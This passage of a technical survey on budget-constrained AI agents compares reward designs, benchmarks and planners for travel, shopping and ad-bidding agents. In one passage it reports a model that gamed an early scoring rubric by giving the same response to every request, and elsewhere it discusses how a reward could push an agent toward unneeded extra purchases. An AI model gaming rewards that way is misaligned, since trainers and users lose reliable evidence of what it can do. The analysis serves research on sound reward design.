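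With longer training the larger model reached 56.9%, compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training, but the detailed results suggest that the trained model isn't better at keeping to a budget. The best 32-billion-parameter agent after 500 steps, which had moved from the first reward to the third in stages, passed 47.0% of tasks. It met all of the user's hard constraints in 55.1% of tasks, while GPT-5 did so in 71.1%. The trained agent's advantage came from the commonsense constraints, all of which it met in 78.5% of tasks, against 23.4% for GPT-5. The table of results doesn't separate the budget from the other hard constraints, but cost remained one of the most frequent errors for both sizes of trained model.

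GPT-5's figure dates from September 2025, and newer models plan much better. GPT-5.4, without special training, has pass rates of 82% and 89% on the two test sets of *TripScore* (2025), another travel benchmark. TripScore's tasks and checks differ from TravelPlanner's, so these numbers don't measure the improvement directly.

Partial credit can also fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the budget term. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes early training runs with TravelPlanner's original scoring rubric, which checked hard constraints only after a plan had met all the easy ones. The model learned to earn points by meeting some of the easy constraints with the same response to every request. Such an agent keeps to a user's budget only by luck. The researchers changed the rubric to check each hard constraint as soon as a plan met the corresponding easy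 one.

In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept an all-or-nothing reward and changed the rest of the training. They built their agent for the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi and trained it on their own travel requests, some of which included budgets. One check tests whether the itinerary is feasible and meets the user's requirements, and another tests whether each detail matches what the search tools returned. Failing either gives a reward of 0. To avoid a long run of zeros, the researchers first had the model imitate about a thousand successful examples. They also stored the requests on which every attempt had failed and retried them later, when the agent had improved.

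On test requests with constraints such as a budget or a personal preference, the larger trained agent passed 73% of the easy ones, 62% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. A language model judged most of these results and agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample of 200.

Ning and colleagues also report on the agent's use in DiDi's app, where human annotators rated 84.4% of itineraries as affordable. That figure is only a rough guide, because the reported results are inconsistent. A pass was supposed to require success on all seven of the annotators' criteria, but the overall pass rate was 82.6% while only 76.6% of itineraries met the users' personal requirements, so the numbers can't all come from the same set of judgments.

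### Baskets, vouchers and target spending

Checking a single product against a budget takes one comparison of two numbers. The task is harder when the agent has to combine several products and a discount applies only to some combinations. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants a sunscreen and a foundation stick, has a budget of 103, and holds a voucher for 10% off orders above 83, with a maximum discount of 10. Two products that cost 112 together are over budget before the discount, but the voucher brings the total down to 102.

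An agent succeeds at a voucher task only if it finds exactly the right products and the total is within budget. GPT-4.1 succeeded at 30.4% of voucher tasks, compared with 59.6% of single-product tasks. The researchers examined 60 of GPT-4.1's failures across the benchmark and found that missing products and wrong attributes made up the largest share, so the low rate isn't mainly a sign of overspending.

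Wang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on GPT-4.1's fully successful rollouts, about half of the total. Imitating these raised the small model's success on voucher tasks from 8.4% to 30.4%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 33.2%, slightly above GPT-4.1. The reinforcement learning reward had no budget term and measured how closely each tool call matched the name and inputs of a target call. The budget affected training only through the choice of examples, so the small model, like an agent trained behind a cutoff, never saw an overspend and its consequences. It learned to imitate agents that stayed within budget, including by running a calculation before recommending anything.

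A price can also be too low in this benchmark. Part of the product score depends on whether the price falls between a minimum and a maximum, and one sample request asks for items that cost more than 121 pesos.

*Shopping Companion*, another benchmark from 2026, also sets tasks with whole baskets. In *ComboShoppingBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) report that both it and ShoppingBench check budgets and coupons only in a restricted or indirect way. ComboShoppingBench calculates what the user would pay, including the delivery fee.

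Its 291 tasks come from the Chinese retailer JD.com and cover ordinary online shopping, takeaway food, and combinations of the two. The researchers build each task backwards from a solution. An AI agent first finds a basket that a user could order, such as a phone with a case and charger that fit it. A language model then writes five or six coupons, some of which exclude one another, and a program works out the lowest price the coupon rules allow for the basket. The researchers then set a budget range that extends 15% on either side of that price, or 5 yuan if that is more, and round it outward to natural-looking amounts. For example, a basket that costs 298.14 yuan gets a range of 250 to 350 yuan.

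The user states this range in one of three ways. In 100 tasks the user gives a cap ("no more than 350 yuan"), and in 103 both ends of the range. In the remaining 88 the user asks for a total of "around 300 yuan", and the grader accepts anything from 250 to 350. Each task therefore has a known solution that leaves some money to spare under the cap.

The agent doesn't have to find the original basket. The program reconstructs whatever basket the agent proposes and calculates the final payment. Of the 1,729 fully successful answers in the study, only 7% matched the original basket exactly, and 33% had no product in common with it. Full success requires a basket that suits the request, a payment within the budget, the best legal combination of coupons for that basket, and a clear explanation of the plan with every amount reported correctly.

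Li and colleagues tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning. The share of answers within the budget ranged from 53.6% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro without reasoning to 87.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning. GPT-5.5 with reasoning had the highest overall success rate, 61.2%, and met the budget in 86.3% of tasks.

A large part of the failures in these figures came from spending too little. Across all the models and settings, 85% of answers met a cap and 87% fell within an explicit range, but only 49% fell within the range when the user asked for "around" an amount. The agent spent too little in 36% of these "around" cases, so it spent too much in at most 15%. By a rough calculation, underspending on approximate budgets accounts for about four in ten of all failed budget checks. If the grader had counted only payments above the upper limit as failures, average compliance would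 have been about 85% instead of 74%.

The lower limit has a rationale. The researchers asked 35 people for the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" a given amount, and the median answers were 17% below and 13% above it. A basket that costs far less than the target may also contain worse products or fewer of them. Someone who wants to spend around 300 yuan on a gift probably has a certain kind of gift in mind.

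The benchmark already checks separately whether the products suit the request, so the lower price limit also fails baskets that are suitable but cheap. For a lunch with a known price of 32 yuan, the accepted range is 27 to 37, so an agent that finds an equally good lunch for 26 fails. The survey shows how people understand the word "about", not whether they would mind paying less. The agents' high compliance with explicit ranges suggests that they can hit a target when the user clearly wants one. With "around 300", many of them apparently treated the number as a ceiling, as a careful human shopper often would with someone else's money.

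This would matter more if a developer used the score as a training reward. An agent with a target of 300 yuan and a suitable basket for 240 would earn no reward, but it could pass by adding a related accessory for 10 yuan. Training would then reinforce the extra purchase. The coupon check rewards saving only after the agent has chosen its basket, so it gives no credit for choosing cheaper goods.

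### Miscalculations and unpaid orders

A failed budget check doesn't show whether the agent disregarded the budget or got the sum wrong. Li and colleagues give an example with 150 yuan of goods, a coupon for 20 yuan off, another for 10% off, and a delivery fee of 5 yuan. Under the benchmark's rules the fixed discount comes first, so the price of the goods falls to 130 yuan and then 117, and delivery brings the total to 122. An agent that applies the percentage first gets 135, then 115, and a total of 120. If the budget were 120 yuan, this agent would overspend by 2 yuan even though the total it calculated was exactly on budget.

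Arithmetic errors can greatly affect results. With extended reasoning turned on, Qwen3.6-27B used the calculator 1.19 times per task instead of 4.21 and made more arithmetic mistakes. Its compliance with the budget fell from 74.6% to 63.2%, and the share of tasks in which it found the best coupons fell from 64.3% to 27.1%. There is no evidence that the model gave the limit less weight in one mode than in the other. Still, making a purchase without using the calculator is a failure to check, and the user pays the same excess whether the cause is bad arithmetic or disregard for the limit.

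A larger overspend penalty may do little for an agent that overspends by mistake, unless the penalty leads it to check its sums or leave a margin. A separate checking step can help without any training. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) added a loop that revises a finished itinerary to fit the budget, and the share of plans that passed every TravelPlanner constraint rose from 25% to 35%. The repairs also reduced the share of commonsense constraints that the plans met, from 89% to 81%.

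None of these environments involves a real payment in its training or main tests either. The travel agents write itineraries, the agents in ComboShoppingBench propose a basket from a catalogue they can't change, and the "Buy" button in WebShop only ends the rollout. An agent in these settings never has to deal with a purchase that has already gone wrong, such as a duplicate charge or an unsuitable item that has used up half the budget. Tests with settled payments are useful for such cases. Prices aren't live either. Li and colleagues use a fixed snapshot of the catalogue, and Ning and colleagues store prices and refresh them every 24 hours. When Ning and colleagues trained with live travel services instead, tool calls failed more often and the agent's reward showed no clear improvement.

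A proposal lets the user catch an overspend before paying, provided that the agent states the total correctly. In ComboShoppingBench, the share of answers that listed every required price, discount and total without an error ranged from 45.0% to 94.8%. Some of the failures were omissions, but if an agent lists a total of 120 yuan for a plan that costs 122, the user approves it without knowing the real price.

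## Training experiments that compare budget rewards directly

The shopping and travel environments differ in tasks, models and training procedures as well as scoring rules, so their results can't show which budget reward works best. In October 2026, Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford published a fairer comparison, which used the same training pipeline to test ten budget rewards and a baseline that rewards only task success. The agents had to economise on steps, calls to other software or generated text rather than money, which the researchers leave to future work. No published experiment appears to train agents on money budgets under several of these rewards, so any lesson for purchasing agents rests partly on analogy.

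### Ten ways to score an overspend

The agents were the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5. Most of the experiments use AppWorld, in which the agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. One of the apps is modelled on the payment service Venmo, but the budgets don't count money sent through it. A budget of 20 steps allows 20 blocks of code, and a budget of 20 calls allows 20 requests to the apps, including requests for documentation. A token budget limits the text the agent writes, including its reasoning. The remaining experiments use BabyAI, a text-based grid world in which the agent fetches objects and opens doors within a set number of turns.

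Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each combination of model size, environment, resource and reward, but each agent had to handle six budgets. They set the AppWorld budgets from the 1st to the 90th percentile of the baseline agent's usage, which gave the larger model step budgets from 10 to 29. Every group of eight attempts shared one task and one budget, so an attempt with 10 steps was never compared with one that had 29.

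In the formulas below, R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and c is its spending divided by its budget. The excess is c − 1 if the agent overspends and 0 otherwise. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 at x = 0. Λ is a penalty weight that training adjusts.

| Reward | Formula | Success at 80% of budget | Success at 120% | Failure at 120% |
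|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc (a cutoff) | R, with the rollout stopped before c exceeds 1 | 1 | cannot occur | cannot occur |
| Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 × min(1, excess) | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × excess) | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2 × excess) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
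| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Rate | R, minus Λ if c > 1 (Λ from 0 to 1) | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| Dual | R − 0.5 × min(1, excess), minus Λ if c > 1 (Λ from 0 to 0.5) | 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 | −0.60 to −0.10 |

Only the Linear-Cost and Sigmoid rewards give any value to unspent budget. Under both, a success that uses 40% of the budget receives a reward of about 0.8, and one that uses 80% receives 0.6. The other eight give the same reward for every success within the limit.

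The rewards also differ in how much they encourage an agent to overspend once its budget is gone. Suppose an agent has used its whole budget without finishing the task, and could continue to 120% of the budget with some chance of success. Under Linear-Mag, Linear-Cost and Sigmoid, continuing raises the expected score if that chance is above about 10%. With a $100 budget, such an agent would spend another $20 of the user's money for a one-in-nine chance of success. The threshold is about 20% under Sigmoid-Gate and between 10% and 60% under Dual, depending on the learned price. Exp-Mag never scores a failure below zero, so any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile. Under Gate, the agent has no incentive either way, because it gets nothing whether it stops or continues.

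Gate-Neg is the only one of the ten rewards that scores a success over budget below a failure within budget. Lamb and colleagues deliberately ruled this out for Rate and Dual by capping the learned price. The cap is reasonable when the budget is a number of steps, since most users would rather have a task finished in 24 steps than left unfinished after 20. But a user who sets a $100 limit for a purchase on someone else's card may well prefer no monitor to a $120 one.

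All the penalties that grow with spending measure it as a share of the budget. Linear-Mag therefore deducts 0.05 both for going $10 over a $100 limit and for going $100 over a $1,000 limit. A trainer who cared about dollars lost would have to base the penalty on dollars instead.

### What the agents learned

Untrained models often failed to finish tasks within budget even when told what the budget was. With 36 steps allowed, more than any agent had in training, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model finished 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller model finished 19%. The larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of rollouts. Training on task success alone improved the results, but the trained agent's usage was roughly the same whatever its budget.

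Agents trained with the stronger budget rewards (Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual) combined more calls when they had fewer steps. They put about 1.9 calls into each block of code when they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The baseline agent made about one call per step throughout, although its instructions contained the same advice to combine calls.

For each budget, Lamb and colleagues found which reward gave the highest within-budget success, then measured how far every other reward fell short of it. The last column below, which they call mean regret, averages these shortfalls over eight experiments: AppWorld with three kinds of budget and BabyAI with one, each at two model sizes.

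| Reward | Share of budgets where it was best | Share where it was within 2 points of the best | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
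| Rate | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

The ranking of the top methods is weak evidence, because Lamb and colleagues trained most of the agents only once. They repeated one AppWorld experiment with two more random seeds for Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate. The three Linear-Mag agents differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate agents differed by a few points. The 0.41-point gap between Dual and Gate is therefore no reason to prefer Dual, particularly as Gate has no price to adjust. The evidence that Linear-Mag is weaker is more credible, because Sigmoid-Gate generally beat it at tight and intermediate budgets with every seed.

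In the table, Linear-Cost and Linear-Mag fall at the same rate past the limit. Once the trainer compares attempts within a group, they differ only in that Linear-Cost also gives a bonus for unspent budget. Linear-Cost's average shortfall was ten points smaller. Lamb and colleagues conclude that pressure to save before the limit doesn't necessarily help, and Sigmoid, which applies such pressure, did slightly worse than Sigmoid-Gate, which doesn't. But those two curves also differ in steepness past the limit, so the linear pair is the cleaner comparison. It suggests that a reward for thrift can also keep an agent within its budget, perhaps by leaving a margin for mistakes. With so few seeds, this is still a hypothesis, though one worth testing with money.

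Gate-Neg generally had the highest unenforced compliance, but at some loss of success. This can happen when, for example, continuing a task gives the agent a 40% chance of finishing within budget and a 60% chance of going over. Continuing is then worth 0.40 under Gate, so the agent continues, but 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 under Gate-Neg, so it gives up. Whether giving up is too cautious depends on what the user loses when the agent overspends, and no user loses anything in AppWorld or BabyAI.

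*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses the same habit of quitting early in a system that controls how long a model reasons. Its reward lowers the score of a wrong answer both when the system exceeds its reasoning budget and when it stops with budget left over. This makes sense for reasoning, where the system could have used the leftover budget to keep working on the question, but it would be a poor rule for purchases. If no suitable monitor costs less than $100, an honest agent buys nothing and returns the money, and a grader that counts this as a failure would penalise the agent for every unspent dollar.

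Gate and Gate-Neg also kept overruns fairly small, although neither penalises a large overrun more than a small one. This slightly eases the worry that a plain gate treats a $110 order and a $900 order alike. But an agent exceeds a step budget one step at a time, while a purchasing agent can go $800 over with a single click.

Budgets on calls are probably the closest of the three to money, since each call uses one unit and the agent can't use fewer by combining calls. The agents' use rose sharply with the difficulty of the task but changed comparatively little with the stated allowance. They may have made just the calls that the task required, as a careful buyer would, or they may have been less responsive to the budget than the step results suggest. Average use can't distinguish between these explanations.

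### Learning from rollouts that go over budget

Gate does better than Trunc even though both give nothing to an agent that fails to finish within the budget. An attempt that would have succeeded at 120% of the budget scores 0 under both. But only Gate lets training discourage what the agent does after the budget runs out.

Within-budget success excludes anything the agent does after it reaches the limit, so the four-point improvement must come from a change in its earlier behaviour, if it isn't noise. That is plausible because the same weights produce the agent's behaviour before and after the limit. An agent that learns not to start another search at 110% of its budget may also learn not to start one at 95%. Lamb and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately. They note that training with Trunc takes less compute because its rollouts are shorter.

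Research on games shows that a block can fail badly when it is the only thing keeping an agent from a forbidden action. The usual block in games is a mask, which removes invalid actions from the agent's options before it chooses. In a shop, a mask would hide the "Pay" button whenever the basket cost too much, while a cutoff would let the agent press the button but then reject the payment. Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that the standard training update stays correct when masks are used, and they found that masks worked better than penalties for invalid actions.

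Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested the effect of removing the mask. In Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 possible actions, their strongest type of agent scored 45.6 when trained and tested with a mask, but −0.9 when the same agent was tested without it. An agent trained without a mask from the start scored 43.9. In a much simpler dungeon corridor, masked agents had near-perfect scores of 0.9 to 1.0, which fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 without the mask.

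This happens because a masked action has zero probability, so training never has to adjust it and doesn't push the network to distinguish situations where the action is valid from those where it isn't. The researchers found that the network's internal representations of the two kinds of situation remained highly correlated, at about 0.8 or above.

Penalties have a defect of their own. In Craftax an agent can descend a staircase only when it is standing on one, which is rare. An agent without a mask keeps trying to descend elsewhere, gets nothing for it, and becomes less likely to descend anywhere, because the same weights control the action in every situation. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the probability of the action in a place the agent hasn't yet visited is at most

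e^(−K)/n

where n is the number of actions and K grows with each training step that discourages the action elsewhere. In the experiment, the probability of descending where it was possible started at about 1 in 43, fell below 1 in 10,000, and stayed below 1 in 100 for over 100 million frames of play.

An overspend penalty could do the same to a purchasing agent. If most early attempts to pay lead to a penalty, the agent may become reluctant to pay at all, even for the right monitor at the right price. This differs from the single-purchase calculation, in which a large penalty makes buying nothing the best choice. Here the agent has generalised too broadly, so it can stop buying even when it would do better to buy.

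The remedy in the games was to keep the mask during training and also train the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. When the mask was removed, the agent used its own predictions instead and scored 43.2 in Craftax. With the mask, it scored 48.8, compared with 45.6 for the ordinary masked agent. A trainer could ask a purchasing agent to predict, before each order, whether the payment system would accept it, though this needs records of which payments the user would have authorised.

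The collapse may not carry over to language models. The game agents began with no knowledge and received no signal that a mask existed, whereas a language model can read "you have $14 left" and already has some idea of what that means. Lamb and colleagues' agents were language models, and the average shortfall for Trunc was a few points. However, that average does not measure what those agents do past the limit.

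### Penalties that training adjusts

Rate and Dual put into practice the idea of a price that rises until the agent overspends no more than a permitted share of the time, here 5%. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the price changes after each update by

0.06 × (share of rollouts over budget − 0.05)

for every budget that appeared in the batch. If all of an agent's rollouts at one budget go over, the price rises by 0.057 per update and reaches Dual's cap of 0.5 in nine. If a quarter go over, it takes 42 updates out of the 120 in the whole training run. An estimate may rest on just eight rollouts, so the price is also noisy.

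Rate did much worse than Dual, with an average shortfall of 7.46 points against 2.92. Lamb and colleagues point to groups in which all eight attempts overspend. Rate subtracts the same penalty from every score in such a group, so the penalty cancels when the trainer compares the scores and doesn't discourage overspending, however large it is. Gate-Neg has the same problem, since eight scores of −1 are as uninformative as eight zeros. Scoring an overspend below zero helps only if at least one attempt in the group stays within budget.

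Dual avoids this by also penalizing the size of the overrun. If four attempts fail at 110% of the budget and four fail at 150%, the size penalties are 0.05 and 0.25. The attempts with smaller overruns score 0.10 above the average, and those with larger ones score 0.10 below it. The agent learns to overspend less, and eventually some attempts stay under the limit.

Under Dual, the agent also learns from successes that Gate discards. Suppose the learned price is 0.30 and, in a group of eight attempts, two succeed within budget, two succeed at 120% of budget and four fail at 150%. Under Gate, the overspending successes score 0.25 below the group average, the same as the failures. Under Dual, they score 0.60, which is 0.475 above the average, so training reinforces them. Once the agent has improved enough that seven of eight attempts succeed within budget, a single success at 120% scores 0.35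 below the average, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns first to do the task and then to do it within the limit. The drawback for purchases is that the agent has learned to succeed by overspending if training stops too early or the task remains hard.

Using a separate penalty for each budget keeps low overspending on generous budgets from offsetting high overspending on tight ones. If one 5% limit covered all six budgets, an agent could overspend in 30% of the rollouts with the tightest budget, never overspend with the other five, and still average 5%. Training would push the agent towards this pattern because overspending gains the most when the budget is tight. Even with separate penalties, an agent can meet the 5% limit at a given budget by staying within budget on easy tasks and overspending on hard ones.

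*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when training limits only the average. A small mathematics model trained with an average budget of 2,000 tokens per answer used 1,556 tokens on one standard set of problems and 3,976 on a set from a harder competition. The researchers intended this difference, because hard problems need more text. Overall, accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%, while the model used less than half as much text. If one customer had the hard problems and another had the easy ones, the first customer's answers would use about twice the budget.

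The same researchers first tried penalizing every token from the start of the answer. This pushed the model towards extremely short answers, much as a purchasing agent might learn to buy nothing, and made training unstable. They then penalized only tokens over the budget. Lamb and colleagues' Linear-Cost also penalizes from the start but didn't have this problem. One likely reason is that its penalty rate is fixed, so a success within budget always scores at least 0.5 and no failure scores more than 0, whereas LACONIC's rate could rise during training. A small fixed rate is probably a safe way to reward savings. Penalizing only the excess removes the incentive to save, so the $62 monitor and the $99 monitor would again score the same.

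### From steps to dollars

Budget-aware behaviour transferred to new situations. The AppWorld agents also did better than the baseline with budgets they hadn't seen in training and on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps. The agents with step budgets were then tested, without further training, on ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars and contacts. The stronger budget rewards generally stayed ahead there, and Gate-Neg remained among the most compliant.

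Each of these tests limited the same resource as in training. Agents trained to save steps in AppWorld were tested on saving steps in ASTRA, through the same kind of Python interface, and none of them were given a budget in calls, tokens or dollars. The evidence therefore supports training a purchasing agent on varied money budgets and expecting it to cope with new amounts, but not training it on step budgets and trusting it to spend money.

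Steps are also simpler than prices, because every step uses one unit of the budget and the agent knows this before it acts. A shop, by contrast, can change its price, add a delivery fee at checkout or charge twice. Lamb and colleagues say that varying costs and budgets that change during a task remain open problems. They tested only two sizes of one model family, and no reward produced perfect compliance across all the budgets and settings.

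In *ShopSimulator*, the agents that did best in every setting first learned to imitate 6,000 successful rollouts by GPT-4.1 and then trained with the multiplicative reward. As with DiDi's travel agent, imitation gave the training some successes to start from. *Shopping Companion* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to an average success rate of 63.5%, close to the 64.5% that GPT-5 reached without special training. But its hardest task, choosing add-on products that fit together and stay within a budget, remained difficult for every model, including the trained one.

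*RealWorldShop* (2026) calculates its reward by adding scores for the task, accurate product claims, meeting the user's constraints and correct use of tools, then subtracting a penalty for invalid behaviour. The penalty covers unsafe transactions, so the reward comes closer to measuring care with money than a price check does. Because the scores are added, a good result on one part can still make up for a bad one on another, and the paper does not compare this method with a gate.

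### Budgets for hiring other models

A few experiments do train agents on costs in dollars, although the agents buy answers from other AI models. In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to act as a controller for mathematics problems. It can answer alone or pay for help from three OpenAI models, which are, from cheapest to most expensive, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 and o3. The reward is the accuracy of the answer, gated by a simple cost limit. The instructions described the budget as low, medium or high without giving an amount.

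| System | Accuracy on MATH500 | Total cost | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 81.6% | $0.19 | 18.8% | $0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 87.2% | $3.58 | 37.1% | $0.79 |
| o3 alone | 93.8% | $5.64 | 84.2% | $2.05 |
| Controller, low budget | 90.0% | $4.65 | 72.5% | $1.98 |
| Controller, medium budget | 94.0% | $6.25 | 79.2% | $2.33 |
| Controller, high budget | 95.8% | $5.87 | 86.7% | $2.40 |

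The controller responded to the three words, and its high-budget mode was more accurate than o3 alone. But on the competition problems of AIME 2025, the low-budget mode cost only 3% less than always asking o3 and was nearly 12 percentage points less accurate. On MATH500, the medium mode cost more than the high mode and was less accurate. A gate doesn't discourage such waste below the threshold. These totals don't show how many individual questions went over budget.

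In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2026) let the user set a required level of reliability instead of a budget, and train the agent to reach it at the lowest cost. On two sets of questions that need several steps of research, their method cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods, with no loss of reliability.

This version rewards every dollar saved and needs no exchange rate between dollars and quality. In the earlier monitor example, a user who required a value of at least 0.80 would get the $60 monitor. But this version has no upper limit on spending, so a user who required 0.90 would get the $110 monitor, whatever the budget. A purchasing agent would also need a spending cap and a way to report that nothing under the cap is good enough.

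*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without cost limits on web tasks that include price comparison. The costs are page requests, delays and failed operations. Adding Lagrangian penalties raised task completion from 72.3% to 74.8%, and a further penalty on the average loss in the worst 5% to 20% of cases, depending on the setting, raised it to 80.5%. Penalizing the worst cases is also an attractive idea for money, since a rare $900 mistake may barely change an average. However, the results deserve little weight, because the paper gives the limit on requests as 12 in one place and 35 in another, and the rows of its main comparison use different failure penalties.

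### Planning during the task instead of training

Liu and colleagues study agents that pay for tools out of a strict budget. They argue against training agents to spend carefully, because tools and prices change and a model can't learn in advance how reliable a service will be next month. Training through real purchases also costs money. They therefore leave the agent as it is and add a planner, called INTENT, that examines each purchase before it happens.

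When the agent proposes a call to a paid tool, INTENT simulates the rest of the task, assuming that every call gives the agent what it needs, to find which tools the agent intends to use. The planner then divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success, to allow for retries. A call that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20, and one that costs 24 and works 80% of the time counts as 30. If the agent has 50 left, it can make the purchase. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, the planner blocks the call and shows the agent the expected costs so that it can find a cheaper route. The operator can also multiply the estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.2 would raise the total in this example to 60, and the planner would block the call.

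The researchers tested this on 765 tasks with a budget of 50 and invented tool prices between 5 and 50. When GPT-4.1 mini received only a running report of its spending, it solved 30.9% of the tasks. It spent 43.4 on average but went over budget in 32.8% of tasks. With three older methods that block overspending, it solved between 44.9% and 53.0%, and with INTENT it solved 63.8% at an average cost of 24.9. With GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, the success rate rose from 48.5% to 76.0%. INTENT generated 1.7 to 2.4 times as much text as the same agent with no cost information.

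All the blocking methods stayed within budget every time, but only because the software blocks any call the agent can't afford. Blocking alone also accounts for a good part of the gain in success, presumably because it stops agents from repeating failed calls. The planner itself added 10.8 percentage points, with a success rate of 63.8% compared with 53.0% for the best older method. The agent with a planner was also much less sensitive to price changes when the researchers raised or lowered the prices of the most relevant tools by up to half.

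The case against training is weaker than the case for planning, because none of the agents in the comparison had received budget training. Lamb and colleagues' agents handled budgets they had never seen, so training doesn't have to tie an agent to fixed amounts, although those agents never faced changing prices. Jin and colleagues trained their controller with paid commercial models, so the expense isn't always prohibitive. INTENT also needs training data, because its simulator learns from records of past tool calls. But a few thousand records were enough for good results, and the large model stays unchanged.

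A developer could use both training and a planner. The trained agent would propose fewer wasteful purchases, and the planner would block purchases that don't fit the budget. INTENT approves a purchase if the projected total stays within the budget, so it would let an agent pay the same $10 delivery invoice twice if enough money remained.

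## Automated ad buying as a precedent with money budgets

For years, developers have trained software to spend a fixed budget on online ads, a much narrower market than a shop. When someone opens a web page, an advertising platform auctions the right to show that person an ad. Advertisers call each showing an impression. Nobody could bid by hand in thousands of auctions a day, so an advertiser sets a budget and a program bids until the day ends or the money runs out. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) simulates such a market with data modelled on a real advertising platform. In each period, 48 programs compete for more than 500,000 impressions. Each program receives an estimate of how likely an impression is to lead to a conversion, such as a sale.

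### From a cap to a price

Much of the research assumes second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Let *v* be the value of an impression to the advertiser, for example the expected number of clicks, and let *c* be the highest rival bid. If *x* is 1 for the impressions the program wins and 0 for the rest, its task is:

maximise Σ *xv* subject to Σ *xc* ≤ budget

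Attaching a multiplier λ to the budget, as in the monitor example, gives:

maximise Σ *x*(*v* − λ*c*) + λ × budget

The last term doesn't depend on what the program buys, so the program can consider each impression separately. Winning one helps if *v* − λ*c* is positive, which means that *c* is below *v*/λ. The program must bid before *c* is known, but in a second-price auction a bid of *v*/λ wins exactly the impressions that cost less than *v*/λ, and the size of the bid doesn't change the price paid. The best bid is therefore *v*/λ. Although the advertiser has set only a cap, the program bids as if each dollar spent subtracted λ units of value.

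Suppose three impressions arrive in turn and the budget is $10, enough for two of them.

| Impression | Value | Price | Value per dollar | Bid if λ = 0.8 | Bid if λ = 1.25 | Bid if λ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | $4 | 2.0 | $10.00 | $6.40 | $5.00 |
| Second | 6 | $6 | 1.0 | $7.50 | $4.80 | $3.75 |
| Third | 9 | $6 | 1.5 | $11.25 | $7.20 | $5.63 |

At λ = 1.25, the program wins the first and third impressions, spends exactly $10 and gets a value of 17. At 0.8, it also wins the second impression, has nothing left for the third, and gets 14. At 1.6, it wins only the first and leaves $6 unspent. Any λ between 1 and 1.5 gives the best result. With hundreds of thousands of small impressions, that range typically narrows to almost a single number, and one λ can use up the budget without the random mixing needed for a single monitor.

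The cap produces a price only if the budget is scarce. With $100 for the same three impressions, λ would be zero and the program would pay $50 for the second, because the objective assigns no value to money left at the end of the day.

The rule also assumes that impressions don't affect one another's value. Chiappa and Wang (2024), in *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning*, give an example with two pages that each have a top and a second ad slot, where an advertiser can hold only one slot per page. Bidding in proportion to value wins the top slot on the first page, for an expected cost of 1.00 and 0.100 expected conversions. The second slots on both pages together cost the same but bring 0.112. A planner that knew the whole day in advance and allowed for impressions affecting one another scored 3% to 6% higher than one that didn't. But agents trained to imitate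 it did worse than agents trained to imitate the simpler planner, because they had to learn a separate bid for every impression.

### Learning to pace a day's spending

The right λ depends on auctions that haven't happened yet. In *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained an agent at Alibaba to correct λ during the day. Every 15 minutes, the agent receives the time, the remaining budget, the rate of spending and recent auction results. It then raises or lowers λ by up to 8%, or leaves it unchanged.

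When the reward for each step was the value of the impressions the agent had just won, the agent obtained only 41.8% of the value that the best fixed λ, chosen in hindsight, would have brought. Lowering λ nearly always wins more in the next 15 minutes, so the agent bid high early in the day and had no money for better impressions later.

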